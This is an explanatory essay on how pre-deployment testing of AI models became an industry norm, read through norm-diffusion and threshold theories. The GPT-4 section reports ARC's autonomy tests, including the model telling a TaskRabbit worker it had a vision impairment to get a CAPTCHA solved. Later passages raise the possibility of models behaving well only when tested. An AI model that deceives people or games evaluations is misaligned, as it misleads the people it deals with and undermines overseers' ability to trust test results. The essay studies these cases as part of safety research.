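# How AI safety norms such as pre-deployment testing spread and become standard

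## Safety norms, pre-deployment testing and the life-cycle model

Pre-deployment testing means checking an AI model for dangerous capabilities, harmful behaviour and weak safeguards before its developer releases it. The practice applies mainly to the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and coding agents, because developers cannot fully predict what a newly trained model will be able to do. Within a few years it went from an occasional experiment to something most leading developers say they do, and for most of that time no law required it.

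Social scientists use the word "norms" for practices that spread this way, through expectation more than compulsion. The best-known account of how norms start, spread and settle is *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), in which the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink divided the process into three stages. They had states in mind, and whether their account also fits AI companies depends on what a developer does, and believes about the other developers, when it tests a model.

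### What testing consists of

A full round of testing consists of internal tests, external tests, a system card, and a rule that links the results to the release decision. A developer can adopt any of these without the others.

The developer's own staff start from a list of harms serious enough to affect a release. The list commonly includes helping to make biological weapons, breaking into computer systems and acting for long periods outside human control. Nobody can test for a real attack, so the staff write tasks that stand in for one, such as questions about why a laboratory procedure failed or a practice network for the model to break into. To get the best performance they can from the model, they give it tools and many attempts. They often use a version without the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, because a refusal would hide an ability that an attacker might later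 uncover. A high score is fairly good evidence that the model has the ability, but a low score may mean either that the model lacks it or that the testers failed to draw it out. The staff also check how the model behaves when nobody has asked it for anything harmful, for example whether it deceives its users, and they attack its safeguards to see how much effort it takes to get round them.

In external testing, people outside the company do some of this work. They may work for a government body, such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), or for a nonprofit evaluator. How useful their findings are depends on terms that the developer largely controls, such as how many days they get, which version of the model they see and whether they may publish.

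The developer reports the tests and their results in a system card, which some developers call a model card, and publishes it with the model. Its safety framework is a published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. For example, a framework might forbid the release of any model that gives a novice substantial help with a pathogen until the safeguards have withstood a set amount of expert attack. A bad result would then delay the release and cost the developer money. Without such a rule, the developer would still report the result but would decide whether to release the model on other grounds.

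### What makes a practice a norm

Finnemore and Sikkink define a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". For pre-deployment testing, the identity is something like "developer of the most capable AI models", so a student who posts a small, untested model online doesn't break the norm. "Appropriate" means that other people approve of those who comply and think less of those who don't.

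People often use the word "norm" more loosely than this. Jurkovich (2019), in *What Isn't a Norm?*, observes that scholars of international relations now rarely define it. Finnemore (2017), in *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms*, sees the same problem in policy debate, where people imagine that announcing a good rule creates a norm. She gives the counterexample of commercial spying over the internet. The United States spoke out against it, but a norm began to form only when China, the United Kingdom and other G20 countries signed on.

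Finnemore also separates norms from principles. A principle can state a goal, such as "AI should be safe", without saying who must do what. "A company that builds a frontier model tests it for dangerous capabilities before release" gives a particular actor a particular duty, and it becomes a norm if enough of those companies agree that they have that duty. She thinks governments often prefer to negotiate principles because vague wording leaves room to fudge the obligations.

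None of this explains why anyone complies. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri offers an answer in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her 2006 book *The Grammar of Society*. She builds social norms out of two sorts of belief. Empirical expectations are beliefs about what other people do. Normative expectations are beliefs about what other people think one ought to do. On her definition a rule is a social norm in a group when enough members

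- know that the rule exists and applies to the kind of situation they are in, and
- prefer to follow it on condition that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to follow it.

For some members, the expectation alone is enough. Others must also believe that the rest may punish or reward them. In both cases the preference is conditional, because members no longer want to comply if the expectations disappear.

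Bicchieri illustrates the effect with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. Her payoffs apply easily to two competing developers, each of which can test a model thoroughly or skip the tests and release it sooner.

| Developer | Rival | Developer's payoff | Rank, if it cares only about the payoff | Rank, if it follows the norm |
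|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Tests | 3 | 2nd | 1st |
| Tests | Skips | 0 | 4th | 4th |
| Skips | Tests | 4 | 1st | 3rd |
| Skips | Skips | 1 | 3rd | 2nd |

A developer that cares only about the payoff always skips the tests, because skipping yields 4 rather than 3 if the rival tests and 1 rather than 0 if the rival skips. A norm follower tests if it expects the rival to test and skips if it expects the rival to skip. With norm followers, the game therefore has two stable outcomes instead of one. Either everybody tests or nobody does, depending on what the companies expect of each other. The numbers are only an illustration, and a company isn't a person with a single set of preferences. Still, the structure explains how a developer can sincerely promise to test and also sincerely say that testing alone would put it at too great a disadvantage.

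Expectations also distinguish a norm from a habit. Bicchieri brushes her teeth whether or not she expects others to brush theirs, so toothbrushing isn't a norm in her sense, even though many people do it. Much AI testing is like toothbrushing in this way. A company checks whether its model writes working code because it wants to sell the model, and it would keep checking even if every competitor stopped. Testing whether the model helps with weapons probably wins it fewer customers, so its decision to run those tests depends more on the expectations of others.

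Laws differ from norms in where they come from and who enforces them. In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, Bicchieri (2014) describes a law as an explicit rule that the state formally lays down, along with whom it binds and the penalty for breaking it. Social norms are often unwritten, and people enforce them with praise, gossip, ridicule or exclusion. Laws and norms can support each other. Finnemore notes that many professional norms in computing began as best practice and later became law. But putting a rule into law does not prove that anyone shares the belief behind it, and she points out that Saudi Arabia has signed the UN convention against discrimination against women.

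A technical standard is a written specification, such as one for running and scoring a test so that two laboratories get comparable results. When people follow a standard in order to work together, it is what Bicchieri calls a convention, like driving on the same side of the road as everyone else. Once others have adopted it, following it is in one's own interest. A standard of this sort could specify how a developer should test, but it would not give the developer a reason to test in the first place.

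She also distinguishes moral norms from social norms. "Everyone else did it" is no defence for breaking a moral norm, such as the norm against gratuitous harm, but it is a perfectly reasonable defence for breaking a social norm. Her example is someone who has not paid his dues because he knows that nobody pays. A developer that justifies skipping tests by pointing to its rivals treats testing as a social norm, while people who reject that excuse treat it as a moral one.

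### How to tell that a norm exists

Nobody can observe expectations directly, and counting compliance is a poor substitute. Bicchieri cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and be owed a favour. They also hunted alone and in secret to avoid having to share. An observer would have seen hardly any reciprocity, yet a norm of reciprocity explained much of what they did. A developer that labelled a new model a minor update so that its testing policy did not apply would similarly be acting to avoid an obligation under a norm.

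Finnemore and Sikkink look for evidence of a norm in what people say. Because a norm carries a shared judgement, those who break it feel a need to justify themselves, and their justifications leave a record that researchers can study. In their example, the United States kept explaining in the 1990s why it had to go on using land mines in South Korea, while a campaign to ban the weapons gathered support. Without a norm against land mines, they argue, it would have had no need to mention the subject. Looking at justifications keeps the evidence for a norm separate from the behaviour that the norm should explain. If the only evidence for a norm of testing were that developers test, the norm could not explain why they do.

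The same reasoning applies to AI. If a developer releases a model without a system card but promises one within weeks, or argues that the model is too weak to need one, it concedes that people expect a card. If the developer offers no explanation and nobody asks for one, the norm is probably absent.

Silence about a breach counts against a norm. But Finnemore and Sikkink also hold that compliance with a very well-established norm provokes no comment, so silence about routine compliance may count in the norm's favour. An excuse is weak evidence of future conduct, because it shows that the speaker knows what the audience expects but not whether the speaker will do any better next time. The United States, for example, went on to reject the land mine treaty.

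### The three stages

There is no exact number of actors who must share a judgement before it counts as a norm, because norms vary in strength. Finnemore and Sikkink describe agreement as growing in stages, and they argue that different people, with different motives, drive each stage.

| Stage | Main actors | Motives | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emergence | Norm entrepreneurs with an organisation to work from | Altruism, empathy, commitment to an idea | Persuasion |
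| 2. Cascade | States, international organisations, advocacy networks | Legitimacy, reputation, esteem | Pressure and teaching among peers, imitation, writing the norm into rules |
| 3. Internalisation | Law, professions, bureaucracies | Conformity | Habit, established institutions |

Norm entrepreneurs are people or organisations that try to persuade others to accept a new norm. Henry Dunant, a banker from Geneva, became one after the battle of Solferino in 1859. He helped found what is now the International Committee of the Red Cross and promote the first Geneva Convention, under which armies treat medical staff and the wounded as neutral. Commanders were used to treating captured doctors and supplies as spoils of war, so Dunant and his colleagues had to displace that idea of proper conduct and convince officers that they could protect the wounded and still win. New norms always compete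 with existing ones. For pre-deployment testing, an obvious candidate is the software industry's custom of releasing early and fixing faults afterwards.

Finnemore and Sikkink say that in most cases a norm also needs a place in formal rules or organisations before it can spread widely, because rules define what counts as a breach. The next stage is the tipping point, the level of adoption after which other states adopt the norm because enough of their peers have. They rarely find it below a third of all states. The norm then cascades. States that have adopted it praise, criticise and sometimes sanction the rest, and the holdouts give way largely because they want to remain members of the group in good standing. The entrepreneurs who promoted the norm keep working on it. After the first Geneva Convention, the Red Cross helped states teach the new rules to their soldiers, and it collected and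 publicised violations.

Internalisation comes at the end of the cascade, when people take the norm for granted and follow it almost automatically. Few people now debate whether women should vote or whether slavery is useful. Professions contribute much to internalisation because training in medicine or law instils values as well as technique. Bicchieri, however, doubts that internalisation explains most conformity.

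Women's suffrage is the case with the best numbers. Finnemore and Sikkink count from 1848, when campaigners for women's rights met at Seneca Falls, New York. Twenty countries adopted women's suffrage between then and 1930, and some forty-eight more did in the next twenty years. The average pace rose roughly tenfold, from about one country every four years to more than two a year.

The reasons for adoption also changed, which matters more to the theory than the speed. Before 1930 no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home, but after 1930 countries did so without it. New Zealand, Australia and Finland came first, and the United States and Britain followed ten to twenty years later, so countries were not simply copying the great powers. These findings come from *The Changing Logic of Political Citizenship* (Ramirez, Soysal and Shanahan, 1997),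 which analysed 133 countries from 1890 to 1990 and found that national political factors lost influence over the century as international links gained it.

If twenty states were about a third of the total in 1930, there were around sixty states in all. Sixty-eight had adopted suffrage by 1950, so some of the late adopters must have been states that did not exist, or were not yet counted as states, in 1930. A new state that writes votes for women into its first constitution is copying the current idea of what a state is, rather than giving up an old position under pressure. Norms influence both kinds of state, but a campaigner facing a stubborn holdout can learn little from the new ones.

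The political scientist Dawn Langan Teele offers a rival explanation for part of the record. She argues that in a plurality of cases, those where suffrage came gradually, politicians in competitive systems supported votes for women when they believed that women would, on average, vote for their party. The suffrage movement gave these politicians information and a potential organization for turning out the new voters. Her account is compatible with a tipping point in 1930, but it is a reason not to infer motives from an adoption curve, since anything that acts on many governments at once can make the curve steep. If several AI developers took up testing in the same year, they might be responding to each other, courting the same customers, or hoping to head off the same law.

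Finnemore and Sikkink say that many norms never reach a tipping point, so they never complete the cycle. The temperance movement was powerful and shared many organisers with the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage, but it never gathered a critical mass. Finnemore later wrote that failure may even be the most common outcome. Women's suffrage became a textbook case because it succeeded, so it is a poor guide to a new norm's chances.

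The theory can be extended from states to companies. Finnemore and Sikkink report that legal scholars had found the same pattern inside the United States, in research on social norms that included the end of duelling among Southern gentlemen. They also mention activists who bypassed governments and lobbied McDonald's directly over its clamshell sandwich boxes. Finnemore points out that firms, like states, may dislike a norm but conform to keep their standing. The small number of leading AI developers is a more serious difficulty, because a single company changing course can greatly alter the percentage that follow a norm.

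### Five levels of adoption

To place AI testing on this life cycle, we have to decide what counts as adopting it. Historians can usually identify the year a country's women got the vote, but a developer can adopt testing in much weaker or stronger senses. If we count these as the same, we will find a cascade too easily, so we distinguish five levels of adoption.

1. A pledge: the developer says publicly that it will test its models before release.
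2. A published policy: it issues a safety framework that sets out the risks, the thresholds and what it will do if a model crosses one.
3. Tests run before release: its staff actually test the model, or something very close to it, early enough for the results to matter.
4. Outsiders able to check: external testers get enough access to confirm or contradict the developer's findings, and enough freedom to report what they find.
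5. Results that change a release decision: because of a test, the developer delays a model, restricts it, strengthens its safeguards or drops it.

Developers need not take these steps in order. A company can run careful tests for years without making any pledge, and another can invite outside testers without having a rule for how it would act on their findings.

The evidence gets scarcer towards the top of the scale. Anyone can read a pledge or a policy, but outsiders mostly rely on the developer's own system card to learn whether staff ran the tests and ran them properly. Bicchieri describes the same problem with norms about private conduct, such as the norm against sex before marriage. People judge how many others comply from visible consequences, so public endorsement of a norm can coexist with a good deal of private deviance. AI developers similarly form their expectations about a rival's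 conduct largely from the rival's documents.

Researchers face the same limit. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), a paper about how organisations come to accept lapses that have not yet led to visible harm, proposes coding the direction of each change between successive versions of scaling policies, preparedness frameworks and model cards, and comparing the changes with competitive events and safety incidents. That should work well for published policies. For conduct inside the companies, the paper turns to first-hand accounts from safety and governance researchers who left them between 2024 and 2026.

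Whether tests change release decisions is the hardest thing to judge. A developer that has never held back a model after a test may have built only models that were safe to release, or it may have a rule it would not follow. Its system cards could look the same in both cases until a model crosses a threshold.

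## How pre-deployment testing was first promoted and adopted

Most of the people who first promoted pre-deployment testing worked for the companies that would have to do it, whereas Dunant was a banker trying to change the conduct of generals. The AI researchers had an easier audience because they were partly persuading their own employers, but they and their employers also had a large say in how demanding the norm would be. Between 2019 and 2024, these researchers, a few nonprofits and two governments turned a debate about publishing research into a written commitment by sixteen companies.

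### From publishing to testing, 2019–2022

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model, GPT-2, but released only a much smaller version of it. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it feared "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It called its decision an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right. Its main audience was other AI researchers. It argued that they would eventually have to decide what to publish and what to hold back, a question researchers in biotechnology and cybersecurity had been debating for years.

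By May OpenAI was using a procedure called staged release. It published larger versions of the model one at a time, so that people could study each before the next came out, and it gave selected partners in AI and security research early access to the two largest. The process covered four model sizes over nine months, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023).

OpenAI had made release a decision that a developer ought to justify with evidence about harm, and had let some outsiders examine a model before the public could. It had not promised to test models before release, though, and much of the study was to happen after each stage. Others soon withheld models too. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* lists Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which built a demonstration on GPT-2 and chose not to release the large version. Researchers at the University of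 Washington and the Allen Institute for AI likewise held back the large versions of GROVER, a similar model. OpenAI was describing the effects of its own policy, so the list is hardly a fair sample of how the field reacted.

OpenAI chose its own partners. This was a weakness, because testers who depend on the developer for early access may hesitate to publish anything unflattering. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, proposed that independent auditors examine models during a staged release and that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access. The proposal resembles what people now call external testing, but with more independence than most external testers have had since.

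In June 2022 three companies that sold access to language models, OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs, published joint recommendations. OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022) recommends "comprehensive model evaluation to properly assess limitations" among many other items, including ones on spam, biased training data and the working conditions of people who review model outputs. It doesn't mention weapons, require evaluation before release, or say what a developer should do about a bad result. In Finnemore's terms, the recommendation was still more a principle than a norm.

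The three companies did, however, give the idea a better platform, because competitors were now making recommendations together and Anthropic, Google and Microsoft supplied supportive statements. Slator's *Best Practices for Large Language Models 2022* (2022) quotes Alex Tamkin of Stanford and Deep Ganguli of Anthropic, who had already argued in 2021 that those at the cutting edge had a "responsibility to set norms and guidelines that others may follow". Percy Liang, who directed Stanford's centre for research on such models, commended the three companies but added that more people from universities, industry and civil society had to take part, because the legitimacy of the process mattered as well as the result.

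### Outside testers and a shared case for testing, 2023

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In between, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI had more than fifty outside experts test the model for risks in fields such as chemistry, cybersecurity and nuclear security. OpenAI called much of this work red teaming, which means attacking a plan or system to find its flaws. Some findings in the system card were unwelcome, such as that GPT-4 sometimes saved several hours of research for a tester posing as someone who wanted unconventional weapons.

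One group of testers came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluations team, ARC Evals, later became the independent organisation METR. They tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers and acquire money and other resources without human help. They put the model in a loop that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate to copies of itself, and gave it tasks such as phishing a particular person or setting up another language model on a new server. In one task, the model messaged a worker on the site TaskRabbit to get a CAPTCHA solved. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment. ARC concluded that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating on their own.

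That conclusion was limited because ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task) and never had the version OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI wrote in the system card that ARC would need both fine-tuning and the final version before anyone could reliably judge the released model. Still, a nonprofit had tested a leading model for a potentially catastrophic ability before the public could use it, and the developer had published the result along with its limits. ARC Evals also tested Anthropic's model, Claude, before its wider release.

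Two months later, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) gave advocates a general argument for testing. Its twenty-one authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, ARC and several universities and policy institutes. The paper defined extreme risks as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It called on developers to test whether a model is capable of such harm and whether it is inclined to cause it. As a rule of thumb, it said developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it pursues harmful ends of its own.

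The paper said that a worrying test result might lead a developer to delay training, restrict a release or abandon it, and that an outside auditor should be able to check the work. It suggested a minimum testing period before release and warned developers not to promise customers or investors firm release dates. That warning is sensible, since a company that has announced a date has a reason to interpret its test results favorably. The paper also asked governments to require external audits of highly capable models.

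In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) surveyed experts on whether they shared this view. The survey ran from 26 April to 8 May 2023. They invited 92 people from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 (55.4%) replied. Respondents rated fifty statements about what the leading developers should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

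| Practice | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | 1.9 |
| Evaluate models for dangerous capabilities | 1.9 |
| Commission third-party model audits | 1.8 |
| Pause development if dangerous capabilities appear | 1.6 |
| Treat model updates similarly to new models | 1.1 |
| Notify a state actor before deployment | 0.9 |
| Notify other developers before deployment | 0.4 |

In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, 98% of respondents agreed with risk assessment before deployment and nobody disagreed. Schuett and colleagues note that the leading developers already carried out extensive assessments, so respondents were partly endorsing existing practice. The group was small, and the researchers acknowledge that they probably favoured experts they already knew and that their abstract wording probably raised agreement. It is easier to favour "risk assessment" than a specific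 test that might delay a model. Support fell as the duties became more specific or inconvenient. Company staff were the most supportive group overall, but they gave pausing an average score of 1.4, against 1.9 among everyone else, although with so few respondents the difference was not statistically significant.

The survey also measured only part of what Bicchieri requires for a social norm. It recorded what respondents thought developers ought to do, but not what they expected other developers to think or do.

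### From pledges to safety frameworks, 2023–2024

In July 2023, the White House gave companies a way to state their intentions in front of each other when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies joined in September 2023 and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the commitments in detail. The first was to internal and external red-teaming of models or systems, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, hacking, a system's capacity for autonomous action, harm to society and other threats to national security. It was listed under making products safe before public release, so it indicated when testing should happen, which the 2022 recommendations did not.

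The commitments covered fewer models than the list of risks suggests. In July they applied to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. Read literally, this wording allowed a company to release a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 without testing it. In September the White House changed the comparison to the most advanced model "produced by the company making the commitment", so a company behind the leaders had to test any model more powerful than its own best. Under either wording, a new model that was no more powerful than its predecessor fell outside the commitment, even if the developer had given it different safeguards.

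The companies also did not say what they would do if the red team found a problem. Wang and colleagues found the commitments too vague to tell whether a company had complied, and the White House had not set up a way to monitor compliance. These commitments count as a pledge on the scale of adoption in the previous section.

ARC Evals supplied the missing rule. After consulting several organisations, it described a new kind of document in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). A developer would state in advance

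- which dangerous abilities its current protections could not handle,
- which protections it would need in order to continue,
- how it would test for warning signs,
- whether it would pause if the abilities arrived before the protections, and
- how outsiders could check that it was keeping to all this.

ARC Evals aimed the proposal at people who feared AI and people who thought it too early to worry. Development would stop only if tests found dangerous abilities, so both groups could support the proposal without first settling their argument about risk. The approach was politically clever, but it depended heavily on the tests working, as ARC Evals acknowledged.

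Anthropic adopted the first such policy on 19 September 2023, a week before ARC Evals published its description, and credited ARC Evals with the idea. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter precautions at each level. A chess program would be at level 1. Anthropic placed its then-current models at level 2, for systems that show early signs of dangerous abilities but give little help beyond what a search engine offers. Level 3 was for models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or can act autonomously to a limited degree. Anthropic promised not to deploy a level 3 model if first-rate red-teamers found any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse, noting that this went further than "merely a commitment to perform red-teaming", which was roughly what it had given the White House two months earlier. It had not yet defined level 4 but promised to do so before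 it reached level 3.

The British government took up the idea under the name "responsible capability scaling" before it hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Anthropic welcomed this in its reply to the government, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, and said it would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke about the company's own policy at the summit, helping to bring a small nonprofit's proposal to governments about six weeks after it was made. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration at the summit that developers of frontier AI have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including through testing.

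At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). The group now extended beyond North America and Europe, with signatories including Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. The companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to publish a safety framework before the following summit, in France in February 2025.

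The Seoul text counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Unlike the White House's July wording, it therefore covers a company that has only caught up with the leaders. The Seoul text also made one kind of breach easy to spot, because anyone could check whether a company had published its framework by the deadline.

### Analogies with drugs, aircraft and security

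Finnemore and Sikkink note that a new norm may spread more easily if people connect it with one they already accept, and that campaigners have to make that connection themselves. An older prohibition on poison, for example, strengthened the ban on chemical weapons. A poor comparison can also hold a campaign back. Opponents of female genital mutilation made little progress while people called the practice "female circumcision", which likened it to something many societies accept.

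Advocates of AI testing compared it to respected safety practices in other fields. Shevlane and colleagues pointed out that makers or regulators assess the risks of new foods, drugs, airliners and cars. Anthropic likened its policy to the testing of cars and aircraft before they go on sale, and modelled its safety levels on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. The term "red teaming" was associated with security work. These comparisons made testing look like an ordinary precaution, which suited companies that did not want to frighten their customers.

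These analogies are good support for the claim that somebody should test a model before release, but a much weaker guide to what passing a test means.

Drug makers test a fixed compound at a stated dose for a stated illness, but a general-purpose AI model has no stated use, and people keep discovering what it can do. Shevlane and colleagues recall that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could significantly improve its performance. A drug regulator can also refuse approval, whereas in 2023 AI developers usually decided for themselves whether to release their models.

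Aircraft engineers have a fair idea which loads and faults to test for, and a wing doesn't perform better because it is being tested. Shevlane and colleagues, however, accept that nobody can anticipate every route to extreme harm from AI, and that a model able to recognise a test might behave well only during the test. Their paper also mentions the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company fitted diesel cars with software that cut emissions under test conditions, as a warning about developers who train their models to pass.

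Security testing is the closest match, partly because nobody expects a red team to prove that a system is safe. But a software company can often remove a known flaw, while a developer that trains a model to refuse a dangerous request may only have hidden the ability to answer it. OpenAI described its safeguards for GPT-4 as limited and, in some cases, brittle.

A laboratory using biosafety levels usually knows which organism it has and can look up the precautions, whereas an AI developer has to test its model to find out what it can do. Errors in those tests can therefore lead to the wrong precautions. Another difference, which Anthropic acknowledged, is that the biosafety system is relatively stable, while Anthropic's own levels would need rapid revision.

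### Objections and replies

The earliest objection concerned open release. In the GPT-2 debate, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued that OpenAI's unilateral decision to withhold the full model endangered the custom of open publication in language research. Google had fully released its model BERT less than six months earlier, and other researchers had built a great deal on it. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI, replying that fake media had never been so easy to generate and that researchers had to consider misuse for progress to be sustainable. OpenAI claimed only to be buying time, since it knew that others could reproduce the model. That time can be short, as when Stability AI tried a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 and the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model)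 leaked after twelve days.

EFF's complaint is a stronger objection to withholding a model than to testing it. A developer can test a model before publishing its weights, and has more reason to do so because nobody can recall weights once they are public. Testing conflicts with open release only when the results are bad. The expert survey fits this reading, since nobody disagreed with risk assessment before deployment, but 13.7% disagreed with a ban on unsafe open-sourcing.

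ARC Evals itself warned that moving first could put a developer at a disadvantage. Cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones rushed ahead, which could leave the world worse off. It suggested an escape clause that might, in some cases, let a developer continue if it judged its rivals' progress to be unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted other remedies, such as lobbying for regulation. The developer would still have to test rigorously, and it would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe. But the clause makes the promise to stop depend on what competitors do, and developers would most want to use it when competition is strongest.

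Anthropic hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies that must solve a safety problem before they can build a stronger model have a commercial reason to solve it. It said this might happen if other leading developers adopted the same standard, so the argument gives a company little reassurance about going first. Test results can also reveal commercial secrets, because a model that scores high on dangerous abilities is probably strong in general. Shevlane and colleagues worried that rivals who saw such results would hurry their own releases. They suggested that developers tell each other only when a model passes a high threshold, and withhold the details until release.

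Another objection was that the norm favoured incumbents. OpenAI spent months testing GPT-4 and called on more than fifty experts, which a small company would struggle to match. Large companies had also helped to write the standards. Liang's remark about legitimacy is relevant here. So is the finding that company staff supported the surveyed practices more strongly than academics did (an average of 1.54 against 1.16), although they may worry more about the models because they work closest to them. The usual answer is that the heavy duties fall on frontier models, which only rich companies can build. ARC Evals offered much simpler policies for everyone else. The White House's September wording weakened that answer because it applied to each company's best model, however far it was behind the frontier.

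Few people denied that the tests were immature. ARC Evals described the science as very new and could not promise tests that would catch early warning signs without constant false alarms. OpenAI's *Language model safety and misuse* reported that real misuse often took different forms from those the company had feared most. A developer might therefore release a risky model because it passed a poor test. Shevlane and colleagues answered that testing is necessary but not sufficient, and that developers should release models gradually and keep evaluating them afterwards. ARC Evals added that companies would improve the tests by using them, and that regulators could later draw on their experience. These are good reasons to start testing, but they don't make passing a test in 2023 much stronger evidence that a model was safe.

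Some critics thought the norm was too weak. They wanted a halt to the development of more powerful AI, and they feared that voluntary policies would replace regulation. After readers raised this concern, ARC Evals revised its page in October 2023 to clarify that it did not regard these policies as a substitute for regulation. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, tried to persuade the critics in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He argued that advocates of a pause had no coherent policy of their own, and that a rule allowing a company to build a stronger model only after certain tests was a necessary first step. He also thought that the success of these policies could depend on public support.

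## Tipping points and how to count adopters

Sixteen companies made promises in Seoul, and whether those promises would bring in the remaining developers depended on how much each company's decision influenced the others. Bicchieri's norm followers comply if enough others do, but one developer may need only one rival to comply, while another may need nearly all of them to. The sociologist Mark Granovetter built a model on such differences that explains why the number of adopters alone is a poor guide to whether a norm is about to spread or has stalled.

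### The threshold model

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) considers choices between two options, such as joining a riot or staying out of it, where the costs and benefits to each person depend on how many others have joined. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must join before that person does, which is the point where the benefits of joining begin to exceed the costs. Someone with a threshold of zero will riot alone. A more cautious person may wait until 80% of the crowd has joined, because the police are less likely to catch any one member of a large riot.

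Suppose five AI developers each adopt pre-deployment testing once a certain number of others have, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The developer with threshold 0 adopts testing even though no others have. The developer with threshold 1 then adopts it, followed by the developer with threshold 2, and so on until all five test their models.

If the second developer's threshold is 2 instead of 1, the first developer still tests, but nobody is willing to be second, so adoption stops at one company.

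| Developers already testing | Number willing to test, if thresholds are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Number willing to test, if thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

In Granovetter's notation, r is the share of the group that has adopted, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is at most x. If the share of adopters at time t is r(t), the share at the next step is r(t + 1) = F(r(t)). Adoption settles where r = F(r), because the current share of adopters then meets no one else's threshold. As shares of the group of five, the original thresholds are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and r climbs from 0.2 to 1 in equal steps. After the change, F(0.2) is still 0.2, so r stays at 0.2.

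The altered group has another resting point, at r = 1. If a government or a large customer pushed any one of the four holdouts into testing, there would be two adopters. That is enough for everyone with a threshold of 2, and the rest would follow. One such push could therefore achieve as much as years of persuasion, though an observer might easily attribute the change to persuasion.

The two groups are almost the same, with average thresholds of 2 and 2.2, yet one ends with five adopters and the other with one. Granovetter makes the same change in a crowd of 100 and imagines newspapers describing one crowd as a mob of radicals and the other as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker among them. Macy and Evtushenko, two sociologists who later revised the model, credit him with shifting attention from a group's average level of interest to how that interest is distributed. Granovetter also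 tries a crowd whose thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25. When the thresholds cluster fairly tightly, no more than about six people riot, but once their standard deviation passes roughly 12.2, nearly everyone does.

The model assumes people can see what others are doing. Granovetter discusses families who use birth control but keep it to themselves, so neighbours who would gladly follow never learn that their thresholds have been passed. Similarly, a developer that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing protects its own users but does not add to the number of adopters its rivals can see.

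A threshold also doesn't measure what anybody thinks is right. Granovetter cites interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom disapproved of stealing cars but joined in because they would have lost status by refusing. Developers could likewise all adopt testing because they feared looking reckless, even if each privately thought it a waste of time. Such a cascade of behaviour might reverse quickly if the fear went away.

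### A third of states, a quarter of a group

Researchers identify a norm's threshold by looking for the level of adoption at which it began to spread faster. Finnemore and Sikkink found a threshold of one third of all states in the history of women's suffrage, and the same figure fits the campaign against anti-personnel land mines. By May 1997, 60 states, or about a third of the total, supported a ban, and in December 124 states signed the treaty. Finnemore and Sikkink write that these states ratified it then, but most ratified it later. On the scale of adoption used for AI testing, a signature is closer to a pledge than to a change in practice.

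The number of supporters doubled in seven months. Part of that rapid increase came from the timing of the treaty, which opened for signature in December, so governments that had made up their minds at different times entered the count together.

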